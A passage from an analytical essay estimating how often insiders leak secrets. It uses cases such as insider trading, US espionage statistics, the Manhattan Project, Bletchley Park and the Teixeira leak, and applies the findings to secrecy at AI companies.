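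The true share could be lower, because a statistical test flags some deals by chance. It could also be higher, because a leak to someone who bought ordinary shares, or to a competing bidder who bought nothing, may leave no trace in the options market. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought civil insider trading cases over only about 8% of the takeovers, so a count based on those cases would miss many of the suspicious ones.

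Calculating a rate per person requires guessing how many people knew. If 100 people know about a typical deal for three months, and one deal in eight leaks, each person's chance of leaking it is about 0.13%. Over a full year, that is about 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. If 300 people know, the rate is a third of that. Both rates are in the same range as the rate for British retail sales, but this agreement is weak evidence because the estimates for deals and retail sales both depend on rough assumptions.

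### Spies and leakers among people with clearances

The United States government binds far larger groups to secrecy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.2 million people with clearance to see classified information in its *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. Many of them rarely or never saw any.

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has collected espionage cases for decades. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people, or about three a year. If about four million people held clearances throughout those 69 years, the rate is roughly 0.8 known spies per million cleared people per year. This estimate is accurate only to the nearest power of ten, because the size of the cleared workforce changed considerably and some of the 209 held no clearance.

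Leaks to the press are more common. When an agency finds classified information in the news, it can refer the leak to the Justice Department for possible criminal investigation. *Leaks of Classified Info Surge Under Trump* (Aftergood, Federation of American Scientists, 2019) reports 120 referrals in 2017 and 88 in 2018, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016. With about four million people holding clearances, that is roughly 10 referrals per million people a year in the earlier period and 30 per million in 2017. The referrals count disclosures, so one person may account for several. Agencies also don't refer every leak they see.

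### What undetected cases do to the rates

Every count of known spies is too low, and nobody knows by how much. The true rate is 1.6 per million if the authorities eventually catch half of all spies, and 8 per million if they catch one in ten. Cases can also take decades to surface. In 2024 Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador, pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of Cuba. Prosecutors said he had been working for the Cuban government since at least 1981, but a count of known cases that ends in 2015 would not include him.

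Press leaks are easy to notice and insider trading visibly affects prices, but foreign intelligence services hide what they obtain. The measured rate of leaks to those services, which is the lowest of these rates, is therefore also the most likely to be a large underestimate.

Still, undetected spies cannot explain the whole gap. If cleared people spied at the rate that officials with early access to retail sales figures apparently leaked, more than 17,000 of the four million would become spies every year. The authorities would then be catching about one in 6,000 of them, which is hard to believe.

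### Why the rates differ so much

| Disclosure | How the rate was estimated | Yearly rate per million insiders |
|---|---|---|
| For profit: UK retail sales | One leaker among 41 officials in 5.5 years | About 4,400 |
| For profit: US takeovers | One deal in eight, assuming 100 people know for three months | About 5,000 |
| To the press: US classified information | Referrals to the Justice Department | About 10 to 30 |
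| To a foreign state: US classified information | Known espionage cases | About 0.8 |

Apart from the takeover figure, the figures in the table don't quite measure p, the leak rate for a single secret. A cleared official may know hundreds of secrets, and the government counts a leak of any of them, so p is much lower than the table suggests.

Part of the gap arises because the groups differ in what share of their members hold valuable secrets. All 41 officials on the retail sales list received a number that was worth money to any currency trader, while most people with clearances hold nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. Counting only those with access to valuable secrets might raise the espionage rate tenfold or more.

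The acts also differ in difficulty and danger. Passing on an economic figure takes one phone call, the buyer can be a friend, and the figure is public by the next morning, so the leak feels harmless and leaves little to trace. Someone who leaks to a reporter usually gets no money but can choose a single document and has a fair chance of staying anonymous. Spying for a foreign state usually means finding a contact, stealing material repeatedly and risking decades in prison. The government also vets people partly to exclude potential spies.

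AI companies hold secrets that resemble all of these. An employee can bet on a model's release date in a prediction market, so the rates for profitable leaks are a reasonable warning for such secrets. The espionage rate is a poor guide to what a company should expect from its staff, because it describes mostly uninteresting secrets held by people the government has vetted. The rate is probably much higher for a few hundred researchers who know a method that a rival state badly wants.

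### Does leakage rise with the size of the group?

Few studies can directly test whether larger groups leak more, because organisations rarely publish how many people knew a secret. Kurov and colleagues tried to find out how many people handled each American statistic before publication, but could not get the numbers from every organisation.

The best direct evidence comes from takeovers. *More Insiders, More Insider Trading* (Acharya and Johnson, 2010) compared the number of investors and lenders in private-equity buyouts, in which investment funds buy a company largely with borrowed money, with suspicious trading before the announcement. Deals with more equity investors had more suspicious trading in shares and options, while deals with more lenders had more in bonds and in credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Because the type of trade matched the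 type of insider, the result is harder to explain by large deals attracting more attention. But the study counts firms rather than people, and it doesn't show that doubling the number of insiders doubles the leaks.

British GDP figures are a counterexample. Kurov and colleagues found no price drift before GDP releases, although about as many people saw the figures early as saw retail sales. They report that ten or eleven people had early access to GDP between 2006 and 2009, 39 in 2011, and about 50 from 2015 to 2017. Most of that growth came before their price data begin in 2012, so they could not test whether the longer list led to more leaks. A surprise in GDP moved the pound only about a quarter as far as one in retail sales, so there was much less money to be made from leaking it.

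## The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park: what stayed secret, and from whom

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, are the two strongest counterexamples to the claim that large groups can't keep secrets. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the bomb, yet most Americans first heard of it when it destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, and the British public didn't learn what they had done until 1974. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside both during the war.

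### How many people knew about the bomb

Figures for the bomb project's workforce range from 125,000 to more than 600,000 because some count the people employed at one time and others count every hire. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), takes both kinds of figure from a once-secret personnel report. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944 and had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on it by the end of the war, though the hiring records may count some of them twice.

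Most of these people did not know they were helping to build a bomb. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, by the American government's National Counterintelligence Center, says the Army's rules limited each worker to the information needed for the job and forbade small teams from discussing their work with other teams. Managers cut up plant blueprints so that no one could work out the whole from a single part. They had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, received a plausible but false explanation of what it made.

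The number of insiders, N, was therefore far smaller than the payroll. Suppose that each person who knew about the bomb had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a year. If all 125,000 employees had known, the expected number of leaks over three years would have been about 37, and the secret would almost certainly have come out. If only one in a hundred knew, the chance of no leaks in that time would have been 69%. The one in a hundred is a guess, but the project clearly did not have half a million people keeping the same secret.

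Knowledge was much less restricted at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, sought a compromise between the open exchange that scientists wanted and the strict separation that General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the whole project, demanded. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists with a white badge generally knew the goal was an atomic bomb and could attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the laboratory's progress. Los Alamos employed a tiny share of the project's workforce, but it held the most useful information about the weapon.

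### Press, mail and background checks

In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium or several other elements. The request told thousands of journalists which subjects the government cared about, and Groves had hesitated, fearing that it might do more harm than good. Compliance was voluntary and the censors could not fine anyone, so the Army also had staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines looking for slips. Newspapers near the big plants in Tennessee and Washington state could print some local news, because complete silence about a huge building site would have looked odd.

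At Los Alamos, the Army began reading all personal mail in December 1943 and also listened to some long-distance telephone calls, according to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Security patrols still confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week, mostly because scientists forgot to lock them up.

The Army checked the backgrounds of its recruits and turned away many applicants at the large plants. It was more flexible with scientists it thought it couldn't replace. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. The officer mentioned replacing Oppenheimer as one option, but recommended that Groves and another general warn him about the Espionage Act instead. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July because he considered him essential. Most historians think Oppenheimer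 never spied. But the policy behind Groves's decision, to put finishing the bomb quickly ahead of security, applied to everyone the project hired.

### What leaked at home

Manhattan Project investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards, and corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. These figures come from the project's official history, declassified in 2014 and summarised in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014). Most of the disclosures seem to have been accidental, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act.

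If about 100,000 people worked on the project at any one time, and the count runs to the end of 1945, there were roughly 7,000 cases per million people per year. This is close to the rates estimated earlier for British retail sales figures and American takeovers, even though the government was reading the mail and the country was at war. Like the rates for people with clearances, it covers leaks of any secret, so it isn't an estimate of p. Most of these leaks gave away very little, and the rate leaves out careless talk that nobody reported.

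Some disclosures reached print. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and the news agencies picked up the item. Around the same time, several Tennessee newspapers reported a general's remark that the Clinton Engineer Works, the Manhattan Project's site in the state, was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

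Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, gives first place to an article by John Raper in the Cleveland Press of 13 March 1944. Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico, named Los Alamos, identified Oppenheimer as its head, and described the armed guards, the sound of huge explosions and how each piece of work was passed from one mechanic to the next. He also repeated a rumour that Oppenheimer was developing a beam that could stop the engines of German planes. The laboratory's security chief concluded that Raper had combined local gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented the article. Groves stopped Time magazine from following it up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

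The director of the Office of Censorship called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Most members of Congress probably did not know about it. The War Department needed more money than it could find without help from Congress, so it told a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few Senate leaders that June. Those leaders got the funds approved without telling their colleagues what the money was for.

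Germany and Japan apparently never worked out what the Manhattan Project was. The project's leaders expected German spies and found no evidence of any, but this is weaker evidence of good security than it seems. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Wellerstein argues that the Axis powers had hardly any working intelligence service inside the United States and missed several prominent leaks. A competent reader of the Cleveland Press could have learned where to look for the project.

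### What reached Moscow

The Soviet Union had secret information about the bomb before the American army took over the US bomb programme. In October 1941 it received a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), names John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, as the source.

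By February 1943 American investigators knew that Soviet agents were getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The laboratory dismissed the employees responsible, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 investigators found a second group of sources at the project's Chicago laboratory, but considerable technical information had already reached the Soviet consulate in New York. The Army had posted one of the dismissed workers, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, and he still had highly classified papers in his luggage.

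The Berkeley and Chicago cases show that officials knew the Soviets were trying to get the project's secrets, and officials thought they had stopped them. *The New York Times* therefore went too far in reading the official history as showing that the government had been unaware of Soviet intentions (*Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, 2014). The history records about 100 suspected espionage cases, which the newspaper called confirmed, and states that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. FAS's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* points out that this last claim was wrong.

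The security staff at Los Alamos caught no spies during the war (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Historians now know of four. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. The other three were Americans: David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist.

Fuchs was the best placed of them. Oppenheimer drew him into discussions about every part of the work, so he knew more than most of his colleagues. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* quotes his list of what he handed over at a single meeting near Los Alamos. It included the principle for detonating the bomb, the possibility of making one from plutonium, the property that makes plutonium liable to go off too early, and much of what the laboratory knew about implosion. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. Hall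 also passed on information about implosion, and about methods of separating uranium. Two accounts from people who didn't know about each other were much more useful to Moscow than one, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that his agents were being fed false information.

Four spies is a lot for a place the size of Los Alamos. Even if 5,000 people had worked there for two full years, the rate would be 400 spies per million people per year, about 500 times the rate of known espionage among all Americans with security clearances. Los Alamos is a better guide than that overall rate to the risk of espionage in a small group of researchers with a coveted secret.

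### How much time did the spies save?

For several years the Soviet government made little use of what it had learned. When the British report arrived in October 1941, the German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria thought the report might be a trap. Stalin approved a small research project only in September 1942. In May 1945 the project's leaders were still asking for only about 400 extra staff. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project by then but saw no urgency. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

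The stolen information then became more valuable. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, already had detailed reports from Fuchs and copied the American implosion design for the first Soviet bomb. It exploded in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. By some estimates, espionage saved the Soviets about two years, according to an FAS article.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate a reliable number, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the material and repeated all the work themselves. A design also could not supply the uranium or plutonium, and obtaining those took most of the effort. The Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get enough uranium, and by 1951 its programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without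 the spies, but more slowly. One or two years seems reasonable as a rough estimate of the time saved. It would be a poor guide to how much time the theft of model weights would save, because weights are a finished product.

### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park grew from a couple of hundred people in 1939 to about 9,000 in early 1945, most of them women. Its staff read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and other systems. As in the bomb project, many saw only one step of the work. They had signed the Official Secrets Act, and people in different huts did not discuss their work with each other. Commanders who received the resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, were supposed to arrange another plausible source for the information, such as a reconnaissance flight, before acting on it.

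Bletchley Park kept its secret from Germany. German officers investigated several times why the Allies seemed to know where U-boats were, and each time they decided that Enigma was still safe.

The work at Bletchley stayed secret from the British public even longer. F. W. Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra, described it in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Accounts published in Poland and France had already described those countries' work on Enigma, and the British government did not stop Winterbotham's book. An official history, led by the Bletchley veteran Harry Hinsley, began to appear in 1979.

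If 9,000 people kept the secret for the 29 years after the war, and only Winterbotham gave it away, that is one public leak in 261,000 person-years, or about 4 per million per year. This is almost the same as Grimes's estimate of p. The match is partly luck, because deaths reduced the number of people who could talk, counting everyone who ever worked there would increase it, and many of them knew only fragments. Still, Bletchley Park shows that a leak rate this low is possible for thousands of people over decades, at least for leaks to the public.

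The Soviet Union learned about Ultra about three decades before Winterbotham revealed it to the public. Cairncross, who had passed on the British bomb report in 1941, got a job at Bletchley Park in 1942 and carried decrypted German messages to his Soviet contact in London until he left in 1943. They included messages about German forces before the battle of Kursk that July. The British government was also sending Stalin warnings based on decrypts, but it disguised their source. Cairncross supplied the original texts, which showed that Britain could read the ciphers. How much difference he made at Kursk is uncertain, because Soviet commanders had other sources too. He admitted to a journalist in 1979 that he had been a spy, five years after the public learned about Ultra.

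### Why the ally succeeded where the enemy failed

| Kept from | The atomic bomb project | Codebreaking at Bletchley Park |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Until August 1945, apart from scattered stories | Until 1974 |
| Germany | Throughout the war, as far as anyone knows | Throughout the war |
| The Soviet Union | Until February 1943 at the latest | Until 1942 |

The Soviet Union had advantages that Germany lacked. As an ally, it kept a large diplomatic and trade staff in the United States, which gave its intelligence officers cover. It also had sympathisers among educated people in both the United States and Britain, some of whom volunteered. It needed very few of them, because a foreign service can learn a secret from one well-placed person. One person at Bletchley Park was enough to inform Moscow, even though the other 8,999 kept silent. The public learns a secret only if someone talks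 openly and is believed, and in wartime a newspaper must also be willing to print it.

Much of what kept these projects secret from the public and the Axis powers is unavailable to an AI company today. The Manhattan Project's official history attributed secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, and hardly at all to fear of punishment. Some AI researchers believe strongly in their employer's mission, but few would see a leaked product plan as a danger to soldiers overseas. A shared cause also doesn't protect against someone loyal to a different one, as Fuchs was.

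The Manhattan Project housed researchers behind a fence in the desert, and the Army could send people it suspected to the Pacific. A company's researchers live in ordinary cities, often near friends who work for competitors, and if the company suspects one of them, it can dismiss them and perhaps sue. It also can't ask every newspaper in the country to avoid a subject or open its employees' private letters, as the government did during the war.

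The bomb project had high turnover, although low turnover is sometimes offered as another explanation for its secrecy. On average, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, left each month. Even among those running the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee, monthly turnover was 6.6%, or about 80 departures a year for every 100 jobs. The workers who left did little damage because they had little to tell, and because no rival American firm was hiring bomb designers. By contrast, an AI researcher who resigns understands the methods she worked on and can join a competitor within weeks.

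Keeping workers ignorant of the project's purpose was probably the most effective protection, and AI companies have largely given it up. Everyone knows what they are building because they sell it. They can still hide particular techniques from most of their staff, as Groves did, though this slows the work somewhat. Companies also have computer records of who opened which file. These would help against someone who browses widely, but less against someone like Fuchs, who was authorized to see most of what he gave away. A government AI project could bring back strict vetting and long prison sentences, but Los Alamos had both when the bomb's design leaked.

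The bomb also had to stay secret for only about three years. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published a long technical account of the project, known as the Smyth Report.

### The secrets nobody can count

These two cases are famous because the secrets eventually came out. If another wartime programme of 9,000 people is still secret, it is missing from every list of successes. Small programmes that stayed hidden until they stopped mattering are missing too, since historians had no reason to look for them. Grimes's three cases are biased in the opposite direction, because he picked scandals that whistleblowers had exposed. Neither kind of example can show what share of large secrets survive. Bletchley Park proves that thousands of people can stay silent in public for a generation, but it doesn't show that large groups usually do.

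A project that seems to have kept its secrets may also turn out, long afterwards, to have leaked them. In 1949 there were no known spies at Los Alamos. By the end of 1950 there were two, Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall became the third in the 1990s, although the FBI had suspected him for decades. Seborer, who had passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, became publicly known only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. Historians have also argued for years about whether a supposed Los Alamos spy codenamed Perseus was a real person, a mistranslation or a hoax.

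## Why people who have promised secrecy disclose

Klaus Fuchs gave away the bomb's design out of loyalty to another cause, while most of the Manhattan Project's other leakers were careless. Intelligence officers often reduce the motives for betrayal to money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego (MICE). Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list was meant to explain spying, and it leaves out carelessness and the habit of confiding in friends, which probably account for more leaks from companies than any of the four motives.

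### Careless talk and confidences

Careless disclosures are hard to count because people often don't notice making them and have little reason to report the ones they do notice. The Manhattan Project's count of 1,500 investigated cases is still among the best figures available. For the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), inspectors asked 199 members of an intelligence wing in Massachusetts about security. Members described colleagues who left classified computers unlocked and followed one another through secure doors without showing a badge. The inspectors did not estimate how much information leaked this way.

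Researchers have better figures for secrets between friends. In *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, Salerno and Slepian (2022) asked about 150 people which of 20 kinds of secret, including theft, infidelity and poor performance at work, they had learned about someone they knew, and whether they had told anyone. The participants had learned 2,064 secrets and passed on 30% of them. In a second study, which counted only secrets that the owner had confided directly, participants passed on 26% of 1,843. People apparently keep a secret only slightly better when its owner has trusted them with it.

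Some of this was probably idle talk. In the first study, people saw almost nothing immoral in being unhappy at work, but they passed on 37% of the secrets about someone's being so, the same share as for theft.

The 26% covers all the time since a person learned the secret, so it isn't a value of p. If the average secret was ten years old, 26% would mean about 3% a year, or 30,000 per million. That is six or seven times the rates estimated earlier for British retail sales figures and American takeovers. But the participants hadn't signed a contract and didn't risk losing a job, and a secret counted as revealed even if they had told only a spouse.

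Keeping a confidence can also be tiring. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) found that a secret feels more burdensome when it overlaps with the confidant's social circle, because the confidant has to do more to hide it. AI researchers with friends at rival companies are in roughly this position. The strain plausibly makes some of them talk, but the finding is about how people feel, not whether they tell.

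### How far insider tips travel

People who trade on company secrets usually learn them from someone they know well. In *Information networks*, Ahern (2017) studied the insider trading cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. He used the case documents to reconstruct 183 networks, in which 622 people shared 1,139 tips, mostly about takeovers and company earnings.

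Ahern identified 461 pairs in which one person had tipped the other. Relatives made up 23% of the pairs, friends 35% and business contacts 35%. Some pairs had more than one kind of tie, and he found no tie for 21%. Half of the pairs whose homes he could locate lived within about 26 miles of each other. A tip is evidence of a crime, so it makes sense to tip only people who won't report it.

Some tippers also seem to have wanted to please the person they tipped. Subordinates gave the tip in 63% of pairs where one person was the other's boss, and children gave it in 70% of parent-child pairs. Money mattered too, since the median trader gained about $72,000 per tip. However, 223 of the 622 people never traded, so they must have had another reason to be involved, such as a favour or a share of someone else's profits.

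A tip can spread quickly. In March 2007 a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned through his job that another company was going to buy the software firm Kronos. He told a friend on 14 March. The friend told his roommate's cousin the same day, and the cousin told four more people, one of whom passed it on. By the public announcement on 23 March, the group had made $2.9 million.

Most tips did not spread nearly as far. In 59 of the 183 networks, the person who obtained the information told nobody else, and another 60 networks had only two members. Only six had more than ten, and the largest had 64. The table shows how tips passed between people in the networks with more than one member.

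| Step from the original source | Tips between relatives | Tips between friends | Tips between business contacts | Average wait before tipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 42% | 28% | 12.1 days |
| Second | 16% | 35% | 47% | 9.2 days |
| Third | 28% | 37% | 34% | 5.0 days |
| Fourth or later | 12% | 19% | 66% | 0.4 days |

Professional investors, who could make the most use of a tip, became the majority of recipients only after three steps. Similarly, if an engineer tells a friend about a training method, it may reach a competitor within a few conversations, or immediately if the friend works there. The engineer loses control of the information as soon as the friend hears it, because the friend has promised the company nothing.

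All this evidence comes from people the authorities caught. Ahern thinks his sample has too few small, opportunistic traders and too many wealthy executives and fund managers. It may also miss people who heard a tip and did nothing with it. For example, tippers appeared less likely to tell their wives than to tell people outside the family, but a wife who knew and never traded might not appear in any court document.

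### Money, loyalty, grievance and recruitment

Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a PERSEREC study, also relies on cases that came to light. It sorts 209 American spies by when they began spying and by their only or main motive.

| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
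| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. Its share nearly doubled after 1990, and Herbig suggests three reasons: travel and the internet make it easier to keep up foreign ties, more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs, and the study began counting more offences, such as illegal exports and acting as a foreign agent. The broader definition may therefore explain at least part of the increase.

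The size of the shift has also changed as cases accumulated. In an earlier edition, reported on by The Washington Times (2008), 17 of the 37 people who had spied since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or foreign allegiance, and ten for money. In the 2017 edition, which counted from the same year, 24 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 25 for money. Loyalty seems to have become more important since the 1980s, but with so few cases it isn't clear that it has overtaken money.

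Of the spies who began after 1990, 68% received no payment. They may still have wanted money, because about half of the unpaid spies across the whole study were caught before they could deliver anything.

Grievance was the only or main motive for 27 of the 209. They felt betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about how an employer had treated them. Grievance was the sole motive for just 11 people, so it is more often one of several reasons for spying than the only one. The wish for recognition also usually accompanies other motives. It was almost never the main one, but its share of all recorded motives rose from 2% in the earliest group to 13% in the latest.

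Blackmail and other forms of coercion were the main motive for only five people, all of whom began disclosing secrets before 1980. Recruitment is much more common and often looks like friendship. About 40% of those who began after 1990 were recruited, two-fifths of them by family or friends.

Money, friendship and a false belief about the recipient all played a part in the disclosures of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. He met Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was secretly collecting information for a contact in China, at a party in 2006. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and suggested that a consulting job might follow. Kuo first asked for reports that anyone could read, and only later for classified ones. The FBI filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket in a rental car, while Bergersen worried aloud during the same conversation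 that he would go to jail. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, and he might have refused a direct request from China.

Motives are hard to establish even in well-documented cases. Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and for some of them their own account is the only evidence of motive. Her percentages are best read as careful judgements about known spies.

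### Conscience

The PERSEREC report discusses Edward Snowden but has no separate category for conscience. Salerno and Slepian's experiments provide some evidence that moral disapproval makes people more willing to disclose a secret. In one, participants imagined that a friend had a secret and begged them not to tell anyone. If the secret was something they considered morally wrong, 33.8% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14.3% if it was not.

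Real behaviour was less clear-cut. Across all the secrets people had learned, by whatever route, each extra point on a ten-point scale of immorality raised the odds of telling by 9%. But immorality made no overall difference when the owner had confided the secret directly. People who felt outraged were still more likely to tell, but Salerno and Slepian think a wish to protect the person who had trusted them discouraged them from telling.

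Employees may feel less of that protective loyalty towards a company than towards a friend, so outrage may have more influence on whether they disclose its secrets. This is a guess, because the experiments dealt with personal secrets and the wish to punish an individual, whereas a whistleblower may mainly want to prevent harm and may have some legal protection.

### Jack Teixeira and the limits of vetting

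Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked top-secret documents to impress people he had met online. He maintained computers for an intelligence wing whose members described terminals being left unlocked. From early 2022 he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. At first he typed out summaries. Around January 2023, apparently worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, he began taking documents home and photographing them.

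Teixeira told the FBI that he wanted to feel important, win his online friends' admiration, and correct what he saw as false claims about the war in Ukraine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for ‘Exceptionally Grave’ Leak* (2024). Friends in the group insisted that he was not a whistleblower, and he seems to have been trying to win an argument.

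The three chat servers Teixeira used had more than 150 members, and the FBI says foreign nationals were among the recipients (Perez, 2023, *Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says*). The public noticed the leak only when other members reposted some of the documents on an open forum (The New Republic, *The Weird Online Profile of the National Guardsman*). When the FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, he had been posting for more than a year, and for most of that time anyone in the chat could see the secrets, though newspapers did not have them.

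The government cleared him in June 2021 after reviewers considered his record as a whole, including some negative information from his background check. They did not pass the details on to his unit, and the Air Force Inspector General doesn't specify what the check found. The New Republic's *How in the World Did the Pentagon Leaker Get Top Security Clearance?* describes court documents showing that his high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate overheard him talking about weapons and making racial threats. The police later refused him a gun licence because of those remarks. This history was concerning, but it didn't obviously suggest that he would publish military secrets to win the approval of other gamers.

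Even very good vetting would miss some people in a population this large. Suppose that 400 of four million cleared people, or 1 in 10,000, would leak something serious, and that vetting catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would catch 360 leakers and miss 40, and it would also flag about 40,000 harmless people. Real vetting is surely less accurate than this, and an agency that needs staff can't turn away everyone with something odd in their past.

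Vetting also happens before most of the behaviour that might show someone is a risk. In the summer of 2022, Teixeira's colleagues caught him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. They caught him again in September, when he was copying some of it onto a sticky note. A supervisor told him to shred the note, but nobody checked that he had. In October he asked detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some himself with what appeared to be top-secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop reading intelligence unrelated to his job, but in January 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again.

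Three people in his chain of command knew enough that they should have made a full report to security officials, but deliberately did not. Some in the unit feared officials would "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that a proper report could have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

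### How size changes motives

A larger group has more people who might leak, and Tunkelang suspected that its size also makes each person more willing to leak. There is little direct evidence that it does. There is more suspicious trading before takeovers with more investors, but the extra people alone would explain that.

People in large groups may disclose more readily partly because each has less to lose. Suppose the staff own a fifth of a company in equal shares, and a leak costs the company $10 million. Each employee loses $200,000 if there are ten of them and $1,000 if there are 2,000. Personal ties are also weaker, since nobody knows 2,000 colleagues well. Salerno and Slepian cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to report a crime when they imagined that someone close to them had committed it. Employees may find it easier to betray colleagues they have never met,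 though the experiments did not test this.

Leakers in large groups are also harder to identify. An investigator can question five people at length, but questioning 5,000 is impractical unless something else narrows the list. Computer records help when the leaker opened a particular file, but not when he repeated something he heard at a meeting of the whole staff. For someone with $200,000 in salary and shares at stake, a one in five chance of getting caught is an expected loss of $40,000, while a one in 1,000 chance is an expected loss of only $200. Teixeira's switch to photographing documents at home suggests that fear of discovery affects how people leak, but how much that fear falls as a group grows is unknown.

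Each objector may also become more willing to act as a project grows. If 1 in 100 employees would object strongly to the project, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one objector but only a 2% chance of including at least two. A staff of 2,000 would have about 20 objectors, who can find one another and compare what they know, which probably makes each of them bolder.

People may also talk more freely if they think others already know. The closest measured evidence comes from Ahern's networks, where the delay before passing on a tip shrank from 12 days at the source to less than half a day after several retellings. Ahern argues that a tip loses value as more people hear it, so those who have it become less careful about whom they tell. But the later tippers were mostly professional traders, who had their own reasons to act fast, and the data don't show how widely anyone thought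 the tip had spread.

The belief that information is already public can also be wrong, or just an excuse. When Teixeira's superiors challenged him at the October briefing, he admitted that the information was classified but said it was available from "open sources" too. Investigators did not believe it was.

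## How organisations make leaks more or less likely

Jack Teixeira's motives for leaking were his own, but his unit decided how much he could see and how closely anyone watched him. An organisation can influence three things: the number of people who know a secret (N), the chance that each of them discloses it in a year (p), and the average loss from a leak (L). When leaks are rare, the expected loss per year is roughly

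p × N × L

Security measures often reduce either the number of insiders (N) or the chance that each one leaks (p) but increase the other. If a new restriction cuts N by a third but annoys the remaining insiders so much that p rises by half, the expected loss stays the same.

### Why access lists grow

Access lists tend to grow because granting a request for a file solves an immediate problem, while removing someone's access rarely solves a problem that anybody has noticed and might interrupt their work. People also tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs within a company. Suppose a project starts with 50 people on its access list, adds five each month and removes one. After three years the list has 194 names, and the project can expect leaks almost four times as often.

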